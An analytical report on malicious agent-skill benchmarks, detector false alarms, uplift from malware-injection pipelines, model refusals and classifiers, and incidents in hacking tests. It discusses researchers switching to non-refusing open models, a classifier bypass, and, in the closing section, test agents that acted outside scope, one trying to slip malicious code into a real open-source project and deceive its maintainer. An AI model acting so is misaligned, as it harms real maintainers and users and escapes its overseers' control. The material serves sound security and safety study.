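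ShieldNet doesn't take code as input, so it can't use an agent's coding style to detect attacks. But even without the canary, the traffic may contain distinctive patterns, because the same agent wrote the initial script for each technique.

Every attack in MCPTrojanBench runs on each call, so the 99.6% recall applies only to attacks that are active while the detector is monitoring traffic. A detector that reads network traffic cannot find malicious code that stays idle during a run. The benchmark also leaves out attacks confined to the user's own machine, for which Yuan and colleagues propose adding monitoring on the machine itself.

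### How many alerts would be real?

The benchmark's mix of samples, about 95% malicious, is the reverse of what a marketplace would contain. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates F1 and also report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless samples correctly passed. For ShieldNet this was 0.987, which with a false positive rate of 2.2% gives

recall = 2 × 0.987 − (1 − 0.022) = 0.996.

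If the detector checked 10,000 tools, 10 of them malicious, it would catch about 10 malicious tools (0.996 × 10) and wrongly flag about 220 harmless ones (0.022 × 9,990).

| | Benchmark | 10,000 tools |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 18,945 | 10 |
| Harmless | 992 | 9,990 |
| True alerts | about 18,870 | about 10 |
| False alerts | 22 | about 220 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 99.9% | 4% |
| F1 | 0.998 | 0.08 |

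The detector is equally good in both columns. Its F1 score falls from 0.998 to 0.08 only because harmless tools are much more common in the second.

A reasonable guess is that 10 in 10,000 agent skills are malicious, though the rate may differ for MCP servers. An earlier survey of 98,380 public skills identified 157 as malicious, and Yang and colleagues confirmed 95 of them, or about 10 per 10,000 skills surveyed. The true rate could be higher, since the survey would have missed some. Guo and colleagues cite a Snyk count of 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on ClawHub, a large public marketplace, or nearly 200 per 10,000. At that rate, almost half of the alerts would be true.

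Whether 220 false alarms are too many depends on how the marketplace handles flagged tools. If human reviewers check them, having 230 tools to review instead of 10,000 would save a great deal of work. But if the system blocked every flagged tool automatically, it would block about 22 harmless tools for each malicious one. Sentry's skill scanner, which has a false positive rate of 23.4%, would produce about 2,300 false alarms from the same number of harmless skills.

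The 2.2% false positive rate comes from 22 false alarms among 992 tools, and chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 1.5% to 3.3%. The rate also depends on how much the detector monitors. Yuan and colleagues counted a tool as flagged if any of its recordings raised an alarm, so a tool in daily use would have many more chances to set one off. When they ran ShieldNet on traffic as it arrived, the false positive rate was 2.9% with their preferred settings and 16.5% with the fastest ones.

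Scanners may also raise more false alarms on everyday software than their test results suggest. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Nvidia's scanner, skillspector, flagged between 7% and 22% of harmless skills, depending on its settings. In the reports they collected on 84,560 skills from the ClawHub marketplace, it advised against installing up to 45.8%. The marketplace may use different settings, and some of those skills may be risky without being malicious. But even at the higher of the two rates of malicious skills, fewer than one in 20 of these warnings could be about an actual attack.

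## Do these pipelines make malicious tools easier to produce?

These pipelines probably make malicious tools easier to produce, but the difference is likely to be small for most attackers, because anyone can already buy access to the general-purpose code agents and models that the pipelines use. This judgement is based on indirect evidence, since the available experiments and threat reports concern chatbots and code agents in general. None measured what an injection pipeline lets a person do that they couldn't do otherwise.

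The argument for concern has five premises:

1. An injection pipeline turns a category of harm, such as password theft, into working code.
2. Producing that code used to take skill or a lot of time.
3. People without the skill can get hold of the pipeline or of what it has produced.
4. They could not get equally good help elsewhere.
5. Writing the code is what holds them back, more than distributing it or profiting from it.

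The conclusion depends on all five. A pipeline could be very good at producing malware and still make little difference if attackers already had an equally good way to produce it, or if they had more malware than they could distribute.

Researchers call the quantity at issue uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a resource, compared with what is available without it. It can be written as

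uplift = P(success with the resource) − P(success without it),

where both probabilities are for the same person with the same access to search engines, chatbots and everything else. The second probability is harder to estimate, and it rises whenever general-purpose models improve.

### Does a pipeline save skill or only time?

These pipelines save time. The MalSkillBench pipeline produced thousands of verified samples with little manual checking, whereas the companies DARPA hired took eight months to produce 57 Trojans.

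The saving in skill is less clear, because security researchers ran the pipelines. They chose the attacks, built the isolated test environments and decided what would count as proof that an attack had run. *Shadows in the Code* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) claims that teams of agents that build whole applications enable "users with limited expertise" to create programs with hidden malicious behaviour. In the paper's experiments, the agents often produced such programs, in 93% of cases for the most compliant system. But the researchers wrote the malicious requests themselves and recruited no novices, so the result doesn't show what an unskilled user could get from the agents.

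Beginners may benefit most from a pipeline's checking. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes forum threads on malware in which contributors stressed that turning generated snippets into working payloads and delivering them takes technical expertise. An injection pipeline runs the code and has the model retry after a failure, which supplies much of the expertise needed to get a payload working but does not help with delivery.

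Many malicious skills take little expertise to make. Guo and colleagues found a skill called math-calculator whose attack code was functionally identical to code in an older malicious Python package, with only the attacker's address changed, so making it required little more than copying and editing. Most of the attacks in MalSkillBench also originated in existing collections. For this kind of attack, the pipeline saves the work of copying and adapting code more than the work of inventing an attack.

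Unskilled people can get at least one pipeline, because Guo and colleagues released their code along with the dataset. Research code is often hard to install and run, which used to keep casual users away. That difficulty is now a weak safeguard, because a code agent can do much of the work for them.

### Experiments with novices

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted attacks on practice systems. Only half could use AI models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

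Hardly anyone completed the more difficult attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and the technical group was 1.4 times as fast. The differences in speed and most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant.

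This is weak evidence of uplift, but it is also weak evidence of no uplift, because the trial was small for the question. Suppose that 30% of novices would finish without AI and 48% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 0.18² ≈ 111 novices.

The 30% is hypothetical, and a lower starting rate would require fewer people. Still, RAND's 157 participants were split across both skill levels and both groups, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of this size.

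AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that the models gave people some basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. A finished malicious program would instead let a beginner skip the basics, but it would not make them better prepared for later problems.

Random assignment is important in such studies. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an earlier test in which 62 Meta employees spent an hour on one hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on another with a search engine and Meta's model Llama 3. Because everyone worked in that order, practice alone could have improved the second result, or tiredness could have worsened it.

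The experiment closest to the case of injected samples is a smaller one, *Script Kiddie Uplift* by Che, Poveda and colleagues. It studied "script kiddies", low-skilled attackers who rely on code they could not have written. In the experiment, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple attack tasks, some with AI-written code and others with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval: 0.16 to 1.71).

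A second analysis, which compared results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen participant with the code would outperform one without it, but the confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes the 50% that would mean no difference. Che and colleagues also found that weaker participants benefited most, closing 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Part of that may be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next, with or without help.

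Results from NeuroGrid, a large hacking contest on the training platform Hack The Box, are harder to interpret. The contest had 120 teams using AI agents and 958 without them. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others, and the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports instead that experienced teams gained and less skilled ones did worse. Teams chose whether to use AI, so neither account can separate the effect of the agents from differences between the teams that used them and those that didn't.

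RAND later gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's code agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Participants in the trial had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges. The researchers used plain requests containing no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in mainly when a process hung.

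No novices took part in this second test, so it doesn't strictly measure uplift. The practice systems also had no defenders to notice and respond to an attack. But the test only required a person to type a plain request and restart a stalled program. That takes very little skill, and most novices could very likely have done the same. The trial's finding of little or no uplift from 2025 chatbots is therefore already a poor guide to code agents.

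### What attackers have been seen doing

Reports of real attacks can establish that people misused AI, and they sometimes make uplift plausible, but they have no comparison group to show what the attackers would have done without AI.

The clearest case of a low-skilled attacker comes from the security researchers OALABS, who recovered more than 1,000 sessions of an intruder using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The intruder had copied the agents onto someone else's server, where the owner found them. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the intruder made requests as vague as "recon this", and Claude then looked for exposed services, identified possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected data. The sessions documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

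The intruder was evidently not an expert, since they asked the same agent to edit a résumé containing their full name and location. It is hard to believe they could have broken into 14 companies in the same way without the agent's help, so the case is good evidence of uplift from a general code agent, even without a control. It provides little evidence about injection pipelines, because the intruder did not use one.

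Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used its models to develop malware, and 80% had misused Claude Code. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

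The rating adds points for the threat the user poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. An account can therefore score highly without harming anyone, and Guru and colleagues state that the score doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They included only accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, which would tend to leave out people who tried something once and gave up.

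In the same data, the least skilled users drew on about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled on about 20, according to ITPro. Guru and colleagues also found only a weak correlation (r = 0.28) between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score. AI may well have narrowed the gap between the groups, making skill matter less than it did. But selection could also have narrowed it, since every account in the sample had done enough to be banned, and there are no figures for the same people before they had AI.

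Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who pursued 42 political organisations, media outlets and related targets, and broke into at least 14. The company argues that campaigns of this size would previously have required a team. This is plausible but rests on the company's judgement of how such work used to be done. Anthropic chose the report's cases because they were notable and says they are not typical of misuse.

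### Could attackers get the same help elsewhere?

The main objection to the argument that these pipelines lower the barrier for attackers is that attackers already have code agents, so publishing an injection pipeline gives them little new. RAND's second test is the best evidence for this objection. If an ordinary commercial agent can complete a whole series of attacks from plain requests, it can probably write one malicious addition to an existing program.

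Some attackers also have specialised tools. Anthropic found several groups using publicly available frameworks that let AI agents carry out attacks, or tools derived from those frameworks. The frameworks cover many stages of an intrusion, so they are more useful to most criminals than software that produces labelled test samples.

Suppose a pipeline lets a novice produce a working sample in 85% of attempts. If the novice would succeed 5% of the time without it, the uplift is 80 percentage points. If a general code agent already lets the novice succeed 75% of the time, the same pipeline adds 10 points. RAND's two studies suggest that for attacks on practice systems, the baseline rose a lot in less than a year.

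Commercial agents, however, sometimes refuse requests, and their providers monitor use and close accounts, whereas nobody can withdraw a generator once people have downloaded it. But a generator still needs a language model to write the code. If that model is commercial, the same restrictions apply. If the generator works with an open model, which people can run on their own computers, a general code agent would work with one too.

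Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that restrictions on commercial models can't work for long, because small open models are "just as good" as the leading ones and will circulate without safeguards. This is an overstatement, since the best open models still trail the leading commercial ones by some months. That delay matters for a new capability, but not for one that commercial agents already had in early 2026.

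The essay also gives a reason for caution. Few people used to be able to break into computers, and learning how usually meant joining a professional community with its own rules. Ready-made tools let people without the skill do it, so the number of potential attackers grew as the tools spread. No single tool had to make a large difference. Similarly, researchers could each be right that their own release adds almost nothing, even if their releases together add a good deal.

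The strength of the counterfactual objection also changes over time. In a 2026 statement quoted by Schneier on Security, the Five Eyes security agencies (of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". So far, improvements in general agents have mostly strengthened the objection. It could weaken if companies restricted those agents more tightly while unrestricted pipelines remained available.

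### Is writing the code what holds attackers back?

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found little sign that AI had lowered the skill barrier to ordinary cybercrime. The study examined how criminals were adopting AI, using a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Low-skilled users got less from AI coding tools than from scripts that others had already written, and AI had its largest effects in fields that were already automated, such as social media bots and search-engine fraud.

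Hughes and colleagues explain this by treating cybercrime as a business. A criminal enterprise needs customers, servers, and ways to collect money and evade the police, and programming is a fairly minor part of the work. They also warn that laboratory demonstrations are a poor guide to what criminals adopt, because an older and simpler method is often cheaper. But most of their evidence predates the agents in RAND's second test, so it may understate what low-skilled users can do now.

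The malicious skills found so far fit this account. Two uploaders and one repeated trick accounted for most of the real samples that Guo and colleagues collected. The security company Antiy documented a coordinated campaign of 1,184 malicious skills on one marketplace. These attackers could apparently find enough victims without writing varied code, although more inventive attacks may have gone undetected.

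The supply of malicious skills is also growing independently of benchmarks. The security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories, and Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 in the first half of 2026. The new total is nearly as large as the generated part of MalSkillBench.

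Getting people to install a malicious program is often harder than writing it. The event-stream attacker needed the original developer to hand over a popular package, which no injection pipeline can arrange. Making money from an attack is a separate problem. Claude gave the low-skilled intruder estimates of what the stolen data was worth, but OALABS found nothing in the logs confirming that the intruder earned anything. In the cases Anthropic describes, people still chose the targets and handled the monetisation.

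Some attackers don't need to make money, though. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report published stolen personal data so that visitors could look up members of a political movement by name, and the harm was done once the data was online. Technical work is a larger share of the task for such attackers, so help with it matters more.

The need to write code also limits attackers when defenders keep blocking their malware. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and automatically rebuilt any that had been caught. Automation can reduce this repeated work. But the group had already built its own system, so a published pipeline would have given it almost nothing. Such a pipeline would probably be most useful to criminals who can already reach victims but have no programmer to replace their malware when it stops working.

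A simple model shows how cheap code could matter even when distribution is the harder step. The expected number of successful attacks is

attempts × P(code works) × P(working code reaches a victim and does harm).

If general agents already make the code work 90% of the time, raising that rate to 100% would increase the total by only 11%. Making ten times as many attempts would increase the total tenfold if the last probability stayed the same. But that probability would probably fall, because marketplaces remove accounts that upload in bulk and near-identical samples are easy to catch together. Varied samples might slow that fall, and pipelines such as MalSkillBench's are designed to produce them.

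### The paper, the samples, the generator and the record

A benchmark project can leave four things behind, and they don't carry the same risk.

A paper that describes the method in general terms gives attackers little help. The idea of hiding malicious code in useful software is old, and anyone who could build a pipeline from a general description could probably have designed one themselves. The detection results are more sensitive because they show which kinds of attack each detector tends to miss. Several of the detectors are public, so attackers can often learn this by running them, but publishing the results saves them that work. Publishing the full instructions given to the model is closer to releasing the generator itself.

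Samples with live payloads are most useful to people with the least skill. Hughes and colleagues found that beginners prefer ready-made scripts, which suggests that finished samples would attract them more than generators would. Novices in Che and colleagues' experiment also got further when they were given code. The uplift is smaller when similar material already circulates. A sample containing an original attack adds more than one that repackages an attack from a public malware collection, which offers convenience and perhaps a new disguise. The samples in MCPTrojanBench target the researchers' own test network, so they would need some adapting before they could harm anyone else.

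Antivirus engines recognised few of the generated skills in MalSkillBench, which might make the published samples useful to attackers. Security companies can also obtain the samples and add them to their databases, so exact copies would give attackers only a temporary advantage. The advantage would last longer for attackers who could alter the samples.

The generator could do more harm than any fixed set of samples because it can keep producing new ones and test whether they run. How much it adds to a general code agent depends on how much of the work the surrounding software does. In 2025, Anthropic treated such software as a separate source of capability, based on experiments with Incalmo, a toolkit that helped language models carry out simulated network attacks. Guru and colleagues similarly expect the tooling around a model to distinguish the most dangerous attackers more than the user's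 skill does. They cite an espionage group that received the maximum risk score although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users. It differed in having built a system that used an agent to link the stages of an attack.

RAND's second test suggests the opposite, since an unmodified agent solved everything. The two findings can both hold if tooling adds little to a single attack on an undefended system but more to a long campaign or bulk production. If so, a benchmark generator would be of little help in making one malicious program but more help in making thousands. It would also help more if it were designed to evade detectors, but neither MCPTrojanBench's pipeline nor MalSkillBench's was.

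The last product is a stored record of successful and failed attempts that a model can consult when it makes the next one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers already experimenting with similar material, an add-on for Claude Code that contains a distilled collection of more than 85,000 real software vulnerabilities gathered by a Chinese bug-reporting platform between 2010 and 2016. The collection is meant to steer the model towards analysing code as an expert would. Google doesn't report how much it improved the attackers' results.

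The risk of a record depends heavily on what it contains. Feedback in MalSkillBench's pipeline mostly concerned whether the expected behaviour had appeared, which a general agent can discover by running the code. A record of which changes got past particular defences would be much harder to obtain elsewhere, and it would remain useful with later, better models until defenders adapted. Of the four products, this kind of record and the generator that made it seem the most likely to give real help to people producing malicious tools, including those who are already skilled.

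Researchers could test these judgements directly by randomly assigning novices to work with a general code agent alone, or with the agent plus a paper, a set of samples, a generator or a record. Participants would work on an isolated system with inert payloads, which leave evidence of having run but do no harm. Comparing how many people in each group produced a working sample, and how long they took, would measure the uplift from each product. A large advantage for the generator group would overturn the view that a generator adds little for beginners. If all the groups did equally well, the counterfactual objection would be much stronger.

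Evidence could also come from real attacks. Guo and colleagues traced code in malicious skills to older packages, and investigators could look for code from published benchmarks in the same way. A few matches would show that attackers had reused the code, though they might have found equivalent code elsewhere. Stronger evidence would be a rise in varied attacks by previously unsuccessful groups soon after a generator's release, with traces of that generator in their files.

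## Do AI models refuse this work, and what does that mean for researchers?

Commercial AI models refuse most direct requests for malicious code, and may well refuse a researcher who wants it for a benchmark just as they would an attacker. Refusals do much less to stop people who run a model on their own computers, which both researchers and attackers can do. The practical effect of refusals depends on what else a provider does to prevent misuse and whether it offers security researchers another way to get access.

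### What a provider can do

In refusal training, developers teach a model to decline certain requests by training it on examples of good responses to harmful and harmless requests. The trained model then responds based on what the conversation contains.

A misuse classifier is a separate system that can block a conversation regardless of how the main model would have answered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one with two stages. A probe, which reads the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines those conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block them. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is open to the public and has stricter classifiers, while Mythos is only for vetted users and has looser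 ones.

When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* describes the same arrangement in Fable 5 and adds that customers can choose a plain refusal and that users see a message when Opus takes over. A research team that overlooked the message could end up with a benchmark written by two different models, so it makes sense to record which model produced each sample.

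Providers monitor accounts for misuse after the fact and can ban them, as happened to the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed. This monitoring requires records. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, Mythos 5 or any later model at least as capable.

A request can violate a provider's usage terms even if the model complies with it. Anthropic lists help with creating malware among its examples of requests that violate its usage policy. A research team could therefore lose its account over code that the model wrote without refusing.

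### Why a benchmark request looks like an attack

A researcher building a test for malware detectors and a criminal planning an attack may both ask a code agent to add a password stealer to a working program without breaking it. The researcher will run the result in isolation and label it as malicious, while the criminal will publish it, but the model has to respond before either happens.

Bayes' rule shows why the wording of the request is little help. Among users who ask for malicious code, let A stand for attackers, B for benchmark researchers and R for a particular request. Then

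P(A | R) / P(B | R) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(R | A) / P(R | B)].

The last ratio compares how likely each group is to send that request. If both groups would word it the same way, the ratio is 1, and the provider learns nothing about the user's intentions. Adding "this is for research" hardly changes the ratio, because attackers can write that too. Anthropic considers it a fault when a model readily accepts claims of authorisation that it can't check. Proof of where the user works, or that the project has been reviewed, is harder to fake, so it can change the odds, but it has to come from outside the conversation.

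A monitoring system that considers volume could flag benchmark researchers before it flags attackers. The MalSkillBench pipeline produced 3,757 candidate skills, far more malicious programs than most criminals would request.

### What the benchmark papers disclose

Guo and colleagues report that safety-trained models refused most of their code-injection requests, so they generated the MalSkillBench samples with an open-weight model that does not refuse. They don't say which models refused or how many requests were refused. They also report that safety-trained models refused most requests for instructions meant to change an agent's goals or role.

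Refusals are a problem for a benchmark like this because they would leave gaps in its grid of attacks. If a model refuses a share r of the requests for some behaviour, and a share y of the candidates it does write pass verification, then N requests produce

N × (1 − r) × y

samples. Suppose a model refused 90% of requests for ransomware but only 20% of requests for cryptocurrency mining, and that 94.5% of candidates passed in both cases, the average for code attacks in MalSkillBench. A hundred requests for each would produce about 9 ransomware samples and 76 mining samples, and a detector's overall score would depend mostly on how well it recognised mining. Evening out the numbers would not fully solve the problem, because the ransomware that the model was willing to write might be unusually mild.

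MalSkillBench did use a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, to judge whether each attack had occurred. This task is much closer to ordinary defensive work than writing the attack is.

Yuan and colleagues had a commercial code agent, Cursor Agent, write and insert the attacks in MCPTrojanBench, and they mention no refusals. The agent may have complied every time, or the researchers may have treated refusals as routine failures and left them out. They don't report how many injections were attempted, so the benchmark's totals can't show which happened. They also don't name the language model behind the agent, so it isn't clear which developer's refusal training applied.

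The paper is weak evidence of how a commercial agent would respond today. One of its recorded attacks took place in December 2025, so at least some of the samples predate the classifiers Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 in June 2026. Refusal was not an issue for CIPR, the benchmark of poisoned repositories, because Zhu and colleagues used scripts to add a single, already public attack.

### How often models refuse malicious coding requests

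*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first tests of this kind. Part of it gave code agents 160 descriptions of harmful functions to see whether they would write them. Agents based on more capable models, such as GPT-4, tended to produce more sophisticated and effective harmful software. At that time, better coding ability made agents more dangerous in this respect, and they did not refuse often enough to offset it.

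Anthropic's September 2026 test is a better guide to current agents. Anthropic gave Claude Code 61 malicious requests, including ones for malware, code to overwhelm websites with traffic, and software to monitor people without their consent. It also gave the agent 61 requests for sensitive work that it permits, such as scanning a network or testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic ran each request 10 times, 1,220 runs in total, with the extra classifiers switched off, so the results reflect refusal training and the agent's standard instructions.

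| Model | Helped with permitted requests | Refused malicious requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |

Mythos 5.1 did not refuse in about 59 of its 610 malicious runs. These could come from six requests that it nearly always accepted, or from occasional lapses spread over many. The uncertainty in the 90.3% figure depends on which is right. If the ten runs of a request always ended the same way, there would really be only 61 observations, and the 95% margin of error would be

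1.96 × √(0.903 × 0.097 / 61) ≈ 7.4 percentage points.

If all 610 runs were independent, it would be about 2.3 points. The 6.7-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 may therefore not mean much. In a separate test of harmful computer-use tasks, Opus 5 refused more often than the other three models, so its lower score here doesn't show that it is generally more compliant.

Wrongful refusals were rare for all four models. Sonnet 5 had the most, failing to help with 3.1% of the permitted requests. Anthropic had noted in June that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. However, Anthropic's examples of permitted requests all involve testing or analysing systems, and it lists creating malware as malicious. A researcher who asked for an injected sample would be requesting something the company wants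 its models to refuse, so the low rate of wrongful refusals does not suggest that the models would help.

Refusal rates also vary between products. *Shadows in the Code* reports that one system complied with 93% of requests. Its requests were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the result is still a reason not to treat Anthropic's 90% as typical of code agents.

### Legitimate work that gets blocked

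Classifiers can block honest users even when the model would have helped. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the first public version of Fable, Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average across all users, most of whom never ask about hacking. The rate is probably much higher for security researchers, whose sessions are mostly about cybersecurity.

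The LessWrong post *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 the system card* argues that Anthropic should get the rate down to 1% and then 0.1%, because the vast majority of requests are not malicious, but accepts that the company has reason to prioritize avoiding misses. These two aims conflict because attacks are rare, as they are for marketplace scanners. If one session in 1,000 were malicious and a classifier triggered in 5% of sessions, at least 49 of every 50 triggers would be false alarms.

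Fable 5.1 blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. To measure this, Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic and had a language model pick out purely defensive sessions, such as patching known flaws or responding to an incident.

Safeguards also hinder some work unrelated to security. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, any consistent difference between their scores should come from the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points to a gap of 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and attributes it to cyber safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

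These measurements don't include the burden on people who build injected samples. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on a use that the classifier is not intended to block. If the policy covers malicious code in general, blocking an honest benchmark request counts as a success, and the company could reduce its false positives to zero without making this research any easier.

### Verified access

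Some providers check users' purposes in advance through verified-access programmes. Applicants show who they are and what they do, and the provider relaxes some of its safeguards for them. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in June 2026, in collaboration with the US government. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), any organisation pursuing beneficial uses in cybersecurity could apply for Mythos through the company's expanded Cyber Verification Program. Independent researchers may find it harder to qualify.

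Whether the programme unlocks a task depends on how Anthropic classifies it. Anthropic's policy has a prohibited tier, a high-risk dual-use tier and a benign tier, and its classifiers block the first two for the general public. For example, anyone can look for flaws in source code, but Fable blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source. Verification appears to unlock high-risk dual-use work but not prohibited work. Before applying, anyone planning a benchmark should therefore ask which tier covers malicious code for a detector test.

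Even approved researchers may run into refusals. The 90.3% refusal rate in Anthropic's test came from Mythos 5.1 itself, with no classifiers involved. Verified access loosens the classifiers but doesn't change the model's refusal training. The test doesn't show whether a verified team that explained its project would get a different response than those 61 requests did.

The 30-day retention rule covers Mythos as well as Fable, so Anthropic would presumably keep the team's requests, and any malicious code the model wrote, for 30 days. This may be a problem for a benchmark whose test samples are supposed to remain secret. But the records would also let Anthropic investigate if someone in an approved organisation misused the access, which is part of the justification for relaxing the safeguards.

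Many defenders won't need the programme. Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning code for flaws and suggesting fixes, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to all Anthropic enterprise customers. But it doesn't help researchers make injected samples. Researchers whose benchmarks work with inert payloads may not need special access either.

### Whom do refusals stop?

One view is that refusals are worth having because they stop casual misuse. When a commercial agent refuses to write malware, the person asking may give up, especially if they don't know how to run a model themselves. The provider may also notice the attempt, and it can fix a safeguard for all its users at once, which nobody can do for copies of an open model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked one known way around Fable 5's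 safeguards in over 99% of cases. That bypass had prompted US export controls.

The record of actual misuse is less encouraging. Claude Code and Codex complied with requests from the low-skilled intruder whose sessions OALABS recovered, and two-thirds of the banned accounts in Guru and colleagues' analysis had used Anthropic's models to develop malware. These cases show that refusals fail fairly often, but not how often they succeed, because people who gave up after one refusal would rarely leave enough activity for anyone to analyse.

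The opposing view is that refusals mainly burden honest researchers, because attackers can use open models. Guo and colleagues still filled all 108 cells of their grid, although refusals affected which model they used. A criminal with similar skills could make the same switch, which supports the point about attackers.

The same example weakens the complaint about the burden, however, because it is hard to argue that refusals both severely hinder research and have no effect on crime. If open models are good enough that refusals barely slow attackers, researchers can use those models too and lose little. If open models are not good enough, refusals also hold back some attackers.

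The complaint is much stronger when researchers are studying the commercial model itself. A team that wants to know what malicious code the newest agents could write can't find out from an open model, which may be months behind. Attackers can wait for open models to catch up, but defenders would benefit from knowing earlier. This is probably the strongest argument for verified access, and the refusals built into Mythos would hinder this kind of research the most.

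Refusals probably stop some casual misuse, and the burden is tolerable for most benchmark projects. They offer little protection against anyone prepared to set up an open model. Open models also lack the provider's classifiers, monitoring and records, so a research team that switches to one becomes the only check on what it asks for and what happens to the results.

Providers could improve the evidence by publishing how often users abandon a malicious request after a refusal. Researchers could report how many of their requests a model refused for each type of attack, the date, and whether a fallback model answered. They could do this without publishing any prompts, and readers would then know whether a type of attack was missing because it was hard to build or because models refused to write it.

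## What has gone wrong when agents handled attacks in tests?

In July and August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that agents taking a hacking test had gone on to target real people or organisations. These cases show that an agent can act well outside its intended target when the environment allows it, even at organisations that specialise in testing AI. They can't show how often an injection pipeline would fail, because the agents were solving attack challenges, not building datasets.

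### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In late July it ran a challenge 122 times, with seven models, to compare two ranges. The agents had open internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse classifiers to measure what the models could do without them.

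AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. Like an agent in an injection pipeline, this agent was trying to add a payload to a working repository, but the repository belonged to somebody else and had real users.

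AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that several attempts had nearly succeeded, and that they failed because people were careful rather than because a technical barrier stopped the agent.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, however, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public for others attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

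On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. However, the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring of the evaluation itself that could have stopped an agent sooner.

Some tasks were misconfigured, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could only solve the challenge by going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, but this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

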